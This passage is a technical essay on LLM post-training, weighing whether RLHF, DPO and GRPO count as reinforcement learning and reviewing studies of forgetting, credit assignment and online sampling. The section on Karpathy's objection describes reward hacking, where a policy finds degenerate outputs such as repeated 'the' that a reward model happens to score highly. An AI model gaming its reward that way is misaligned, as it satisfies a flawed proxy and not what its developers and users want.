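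The size of the drift may not fully explain how much of its earlier performance a model retains. In a small experiment, *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026) compared two models that had moved almost equally far from the original. The model trained on fixed demonstrations retained 83% of its earlier performance, while the one that learned from a teacher's feedback on its own responses retained 95%. The paper measured drift with a different statistic from KL divergence, so the result qualifies the law in *RL's Razor* without refuting it.

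During reinforcement learning, a model can also lose abilities it has just learned, even while its average accuracy rises. With group baselines, a problem that the model solves in every sample no longer contributes to the gradient, but updates from other problems still change the shared weights. *Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain* (2026) describes training as two opposing flows, in which the model learns to solve some problems and forgets how to solve others it had mastered.

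Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, isolated this effect by collecting the successful responses from GRPO runs and using them for supervised training, in their original order for one model and shuffled for another. For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on programming problems, final accuracy was 53.2% for the ordered model and 57.0% for the shuffled one. The ordered model had learned more during training, but its accuracy on each problem ended an average of 12.4 points below its best, compared with 4.3 points for the shuffled model. The ordered model forgot more in all six settings tested, although its final accuracy was lower in only four.

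Shuffling is impossible in a live run because the later responses don't exist yet. Shen and colleagues instead stored past successes and trained on a sample of them alongside the new responses. In reinforcement learning, this replay reduced forgetting, matched or improved final accuracy, and let the model solve more problems in repeated attempts. A KL penalty helped less consistently, perhaps because it pulls the model towards a reference policy from before training, which had not yet learned the new skills.

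## Does preference fine-tuning count as reinforcement learning?

In Shenfeld and colleagues' experiments, a model trained to imitate its own correct answers forgot as little as one trained with GRPO. This raises the question of whether GRPO is reinforcement learning or just supervised fine-tuning. Critics have also questioned whether RLHF is reinforcement learning, but for a different reason.

### What the term can require

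The field's standard textbook defines reinforcement learning by the problem it solves. A learner tries actions, receives a number that rates the result, and aims for as much reward as possible over time. Any method well suited to that problem counts. The textbook and the critics of RLHF together suggest five criteria:

1. The feedback rates what the learner did. In supervised learning, it supplies the correct action instead.
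2. The learner collects its own data by trying actions.
3. Actions can pay off much later, so the learner has to work out which ones earned the reward.
4. The environment responds, so an action changes the situation the learner faces next.
5. The reward is the real goal, so maximising it achieves what people want.

In the textbook's account, the reward defines the goal, so it doesn't have to match what people want. A badly chosen reward just means a badly chosen goal. The textbook does distinguish problems by their environment. In a contextual bandit, each action affects only its immediate reward, and the textbook places this case between the simplest bandits and "the full reinforcement learning problem". A method can therefore count as reinforcement learning without addressing the full problem.

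The table scores four kinds of training. DPO here means the original version, which trains on a fixed set of compared responses.

| Criterion | RLHF with PPO | DPO | RLVR with GRPO | Multi-turn agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluative feedback | Yes | Yes, as comparisons | Yes | Yes |
| Own data | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Delayed consequences | Yes, and a critic assigns credit | No explicit credit assignment | Yes, but every token gets equal credit | Yes, often over many turns |
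| Responsive environment | No | No | No | Yes |
| Reward is the real goal | No, a learned proxy | No, the same human comparisons | Nearly, if the checker covers the whole task | Depends on the checks |

The answer for a responsive environment is "No" because, in plain text, each token changes the state only by recording the model's own choice, though one could dispute this since the state does change.

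Learning from human preferences doesn't by itself make a task a bandit problem. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), RLHF in control tasks usually assumes that an episode's reward is the sum of the rewards for its steps. The reward model can then learn to favour individual good steps, which a single score for a whole response doesn't directly identify.

### Karpathy's objection to the reward

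In *RLHF is just barely RL* (2024), the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy imagined using RLHF to train AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program. People would compare perhaps 100,000 pairs of board positions, and a reward model would learn to predict which position in each pair they preferred. AlphaGo would then learn to reach positions that the reward model scored highly.

Karpathy expected this to fail for two reasons. Positions that look good to people may not win games. Worse, the program would soon find positions unlike anything in the reward model's training data that got high scores by accident. Similarly, a language model trained for too long might answer many prompts with "The the the the the the" because the reward model happens to rate it highly. Developers can add such responses to the reward model's training data, but the policy will find others, so they have to stop training after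 a few hundred or a few thousand steps. AlphaGo could keep improving because it was rewarded for winning games, which can't be faked.

This is a practical limit, and DeepSeek confined preference rewards to the last 400 steps of R1's training because of it. But the objection is to the reward. Karpathy describes the last stage of his imagined AlphaGo training as "you run RL with respect to it", where "it" is the reward model. If a developer replaces the reward model with an answer checker and leaves PPO unchanged, most of the objection disappears. Similarly, a robot that learns to exploit a badly designed reward is still doing reinforcement learning.

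In 2024, Karpathy saw no convincing example of "actual RL" on a language model in an open domain. RLVR has since filled part of that gap. According to Lambert, reinforcement learning for DeepSeek-R1 took 147,000 GPU-hours, about 5% of the 2.8 million used to pretrain its base model. The reinforcement learning stage for Olmo 3.1 Think 32B, released in December 2025, ran for four weeks on 200 GPUs. Such long runs would make little sense with a reward model that the policy can exploit after a few thousand steps.

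Many tasks still lack an objective reward. Karpathy's examples of requests without one included rewriting Java code in Python and telling a joke. Tests can check the code, but there is no comparable check for the joke.

### GRPO as filtered fine-tuning

In *RL in Name Only?*, Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025) make a different objection, which applies even when the reward is reliable. They criticise DeepSeek-R1's version of RLVR for assuming that the state is just the sequence of tokens so far and that every token gets an equal share of one final reward. In their view, these assumptions turn the task into a contextual bandit and GRPO into filtered iterative supervised fine-tuning. That method repeatedly samples responses from the model, uses a checker to sort them into correct and incorrect, and trains the model on the sorted responses.

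The derivation starts from GRPO's objective. Samineni and colleagues drop the KL penalty, on the grounds that it has little effect on performance. They also assume that every probability ratio stays inside the clipping range, so clipping does nothing. Because all tokens in response $y_i$ share the advantage $\hat A_i$, it can move outside the sum over tokens:

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{\hat A_i}{|y_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\rho_{i,t}\right],$$

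where $|y_i|$ is the length of the response. With a pass-or-fail reward, each group has only two different advantages. If a fraction $p$ of its responses are correct, they are

$$\hat A^+=\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}},\qquad \hat A^-=-\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}}.$$

In a group of five responses with one correct, the correct response gets a weight of 2 and each wrong one gets −0.5. Since $\nabla\rho=\rho\,\nabla\log\pi$, the update raises the log-probability of tokens in correct responses and lowers that of tokens in wrong ones. Samineni and colleagues' own method does the same but with fixed weights of 0.5 for correct responses and −0.5 for wrong ones.

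They tested versions of this method on GSM8K and Countdown, sampling five responses per question. The table gives the accuracy of two Qwen2.5 models.

| Training | GSM8K, 0.5B | Countdown, 0.5B | GSM8K, 1.5B | Countdown, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.05 | 22.67 | 0.09 |
| GRPO | 55.87 | 37.73 | 78.24 | 71.43 |
| GRPO without KL penalty | 55.19 | 42.43 | 76.87 | 70.82 |
| Filtered, correct responses only | 51.71 | 44.01 | 74.98 | 53.57 |
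| Filtered, wrong responses only | 55.27 | 0.00 | 76.04 | 0.00 |
| Filtered, both | 55.72 | 37.86 | 76.37 | 65.89 |

Training on both kinds of response came close to GRPO in three of the four columns and scored 5.5 points lower in the last. It also roughly matched GRPO and PPO on GSM8K for two larger models, DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B.

GSM8K is a weak test of the difference, though. Training only on wrong responses, which gives the model no correct solutions to reinforce, still raised the smaller model from 0.07% to 55.27%. The model could probably solve many of these problems already and mainly had to learn to present its answers properly. On Countdown, which separates the methods better, the choice of responses mattered a great deal.

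The methods also differed on problems outside the training set. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct scored 40.8% on MATH-500 before training on GSM8K, 49.4% after training with the filtered method, and 34.0% after training with GRPO.

### What the equivalence proves

The algebra is correct, but it doesn't exclude GRPO from reinforcement learning, because every REINFORCE update is also a log-likelihood gradient weighted by reward.

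The filtered methods are closely related to REINFORCE. With a reward of 1 or 0 and a baseline fixed at 0.5, REINFORCE gives correct responses an advantage of +0.5 and wrong ones −0.5, the same weights the combined method uses. Moving the baseline to 0 leaves only the correct responses with a nonzero advantage, and moving it to 1 leaves only the wrong ones. The experiment therefore mostly compares GRPO's group baseline with three fixed baselines.

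This may explain the results on Countdown. When the model almost always fails, a baseline of 1 is far from the average reward, so the updates are very noisy. A baseline of 0, which means training only on correct responses, suits a model that rarely succeeds, and it gave the 0.5-billion-parameter model its best score. It works much less well when the model often succeeds, and the 1.5-billion-parameter model trained this way scored almost 18 points lower than with GRPO.

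The filtered method also keeps most of GRPO's steps. It samples from the current policy, corrects for older data with the probability ratio, clips that ratio, and discards groups whose responses are all correct or all wrong. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning does none of this and has no negative examples. In the textbook's terms, the checker evaluates the model's responses but doesn't show it the right one. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct solved no Countdown problems at the start, and GRPO and the filtered methods all finished at 0%. Supervised fine-tuning could have used solutions written by someone else.

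GRPO gives every part of a response equal credit, but the task doesn't require this. PPO and VinePPO assign different credit to different parts of the same kind of response. Fixed rules and a single reward at the end don't separate language models from Go, Karpathy's example of real reinforcement learning, because Go has both, though it also has an opponent who responds to the player's moves.

Samineni and colleagues are more persuasive about why responses get longer during training. GRPO's original loss divides each response's advantage by its length, so it penalizes each token of a wrong response less when the response is longer. With an advantage of −1, the penalty per token is 0.01 for a 100-token response and 0.001 for a 1,000-token response. On Countdown, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's wrong responses first got shorter and then much longer, both with GRPO and with the combined filtered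 method. When the model trained only on correct responses, its wrong responses stayed about as long as its correct ones.

Longer responses are thus poor evidence that a model has learned to reason better. But the bias toward longer responses comes from dividing by length, which Dr. GRPO doesn't do. Equal credit alone would not produce this bias.

Their narrower conclusion is that the gains came from sampling and filtering, and didn't require working out which tokens mattered. That is plausible for these tasks, where responses had at most 1,024 tokens. But finer credit assignment can still help, since VinePPO improved on GRPO even on GSM8K.

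### DPO and the value of fresh samples

DPO comes much closer to supervised learning. For a preferred response $y^+$ and a rejected one $y^-$, its loss is

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y^+)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y^-)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-)}\right),$$

where $\sigma$ is the function that turns log-odds into a probability. This is the loss of a classifier that predicts which response people preferred. The policy never has to write anything during training. Yet under idealised conditions DPO reaches the same optimum as RLHF with a KL penalty, so it solves a reinforcement learning problem by a supervised method.

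*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves that RLHF and DPO produce the same policy if the reward model and the policy can express the same set of reward functions and training finds the exact optimum. Under these conditions, the computing time RLHF uses to sample from the policy doesn't lead to a better result. The reward model learns from the same human comparisons that DPO uses, so it can't contain more information about people's preferences than those comparisons do, and sampling new responses for it to score adds none.

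In practice, training on samples from the policy improved results. Swamy and colleagues trained Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO's loss for both offline and online training so that only the data differed. The offline version trained on human comparisons. In the online version, the policy generated 25 summaries per prompt, a reward model trained on those same comparisons ranked them, and DPO trained the policy on the best and worst. With equal numbers of gradient steps, the online version's win rate was 10 to 12 points higher, and the gap stayed about the same when they reduced the amount of preference data. One round of online training also improved a policy already trained with offline DPO.

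Several explanations fitted the results poorly. Nearly tripling the number of prompts barely changed the win rate, though it should have helped if extra samples made the optimisation easier. The gain also remained when all the training comparisons came from a single model's summaries, so the reward model did not need unusually varied data.

Swamy and colleagues think the best explanation is that judging a summary is easier than writing one. They compare this to a maze, where a learner can recognise a good route just by knowing that it should reach the exit without crossing a wall, but must know which way to turn at every point to produce one. On this account, a reward model can learn a fairly simple rule from limited data, and reinforcement learning then searches only among policies that do well by that rule, while DPO has to learn the more complicated policy directly.

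If this explanation is right, sampling should stop helping when judging a summary is as hard as writing one. For two-word summaries, which need hardly any planning, the online version gained at most about one point. It gained nothing when the reward was ROUGE-L, which measures how many words of a summary appear in the same order in a human reference. To judge a summary by ROUGE-L, a model has to know the reference, and then it could write the summary by copying it.

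Karpathy had noticed the same gap in people. Most people would struggle to write a good poem about paperclips, but they can pick the best of several. He considered this one of the main reasons RLHF is useful despite its weak reward.

The experiments cover only summarisation with fairly small models, and the theory predicts that the advantage would vanish with unlimited comparisons. The experiments also provide no evidence in favour of PPO's update, because both versions used DPO's. They do show that the loss function alone doesn't determine whether a method is reinforcement learning, since offline and online DPO use the same loss but only online DPO meets the criterion of collecting its own data.

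### Training towards a moving target

Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms*, offer a way to compare supervised and reinforcement learning without choosing a label. The paper, from October 2026, describes each algorithm by the distribution it tries to match. Supervised fine-tuning matches the distribution of responses in its dataset. With a pass-or-fail reward $r$, the corresponding target for reinforcement learning is the model's own distribution restricted to correct responses:

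$$\pi^+(y)=\frac{r(y)\,\pi(y)}{q},$$

where $q$ is the model's success rate on the prompt. Every correct response is $1/q$ times as probable under the target as under the model, so

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^+\,\|\,\pi)=-\log q.$$

Matching the target therefore means maximising $\log q$, as the recent algorithm MaxRL does, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the success rate $q$ itself. Because $\nabla q=q\,\nabla\log q$, the two gradients point in the same direction on a single prompt, but ordinary reinforcement learning gives a prompt with a 1% success rate only a hundredth of the weight that maximising $\log q$ gives it.

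This partly supports Samineni and colleagues, since reinforcement learning now looks like fine-tuning on the model's own correct answers. The important difference from ordinary fine-tuning is that the target changes as the model changes.

Suppose a model has two equally good wordings of an answer and uses each half the time. Sampling noise in one update might shift the split to 60:40 or 40:60, with equal probability. Averaged over the two outcomes, each wording still has a probability of 50%, but entropy falls from 0.693 to 0.673 in both. In supervised fine-tuning on an evenly split dataset, later batches would pull the model back toward an even split, but in reinforcement learning the next samples come from the shifted model, so nothing corrects the shift.

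Huang and colleagues call this variance accumulation. They prove that when a model trains on its own samples and every sample gets the same reward, expected entropy falls, provided entropy is a concave function of the weights along each update. This holds even when every reward is −1, which might be expected to raise entropy by penalising the most common responses. Their experiments matched the prediction. When they used baselines to reduce noise in ordinary reinforcement learning, entropy fell more slowly and the final training reward was similar.

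They also designed a KL penalty that acts only on the distribution of correct responses, so the model can abandon wrong answers freely but is discouraged from losing the variety of its correct ones. With Qwen3-1.7B-Base on the MATH dataset, this penalty allowed higher accuracy than an ordinary KL penalty that preserved about as much variety. Models trained with no penalty did best on problems like those in the training set, but collapsed on a much harder set of competition problems.

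The framework applies most cleanly to pass-or-fail rewards and ideal updates, and real training departs from both. It still explains why the word "iterative" matters in "filtered iterative supervised fine-tuning", because repeatedly sampling from a changing model creates problems that a fixed dataset does not.

### What depends on the label

RLHF with PPO and RLVR with GRPO are reinforcement learning by the textbook's standard, but when the model only generates text, they solve a contextual bandit problem rather than the full reinforcement learning problem. Offline DPO is supervised learning aimed at the same objective as RLHF. Training agents over many turns meets the criteria for the full problem.

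This classification helps decide which theory applies. Policy gradients and baselines work in both bandits and longer tasks. Theories about exploring an unknown environment matter much less for text, because appending a token has a known effect. Finding a good response can still be hard. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) proves that, in the worst case, training on outcome rewards may need exponentially many reward queries to improve much on the base model.

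The label also affects which earlier research people find. Before RLHF became common, researchers used user feedback to improve translation systems and called this "bandit structured prediction". According to *One Framework to Rule Them All* (2025), the algorithms in that work do not differ markedly from those in RLHF for language models.

When choosing tools, asking where the responses come from is more useful than asking whether a method counts as reinforcement learning. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) divides the whole field into methods that learn from the current model's own outputs and methods that learn from other data. This groups online DPO with GRPO, and offline DPO with ordinary fine-tuning. The division also fits the evidence on forgetting better than the usual labels do, but it doesn't determine whether to add a critic.

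The label "reinforcement learning" is most harmful when it leads people to expect that more training will bring more skill, as it did for AlphaGo. That holds only while the reward stays reliable.

The comparison with games fits agents best, because their actions have consequences outside the text. Swamy and colleagues expect online training to have a larger advantage on such tasks, since planning over many turns makes acting well much harder than judging the result, but they have not tested this. Karpathy has also come to favour training in interactive environments, where a model acts and sees what happens. According to The Decoder's *AI researcher Andrej Karpathy says he's bearish on reinforcement learning for LLM training*, he thinks the main obstacle is building enough varied, high-quality environments.
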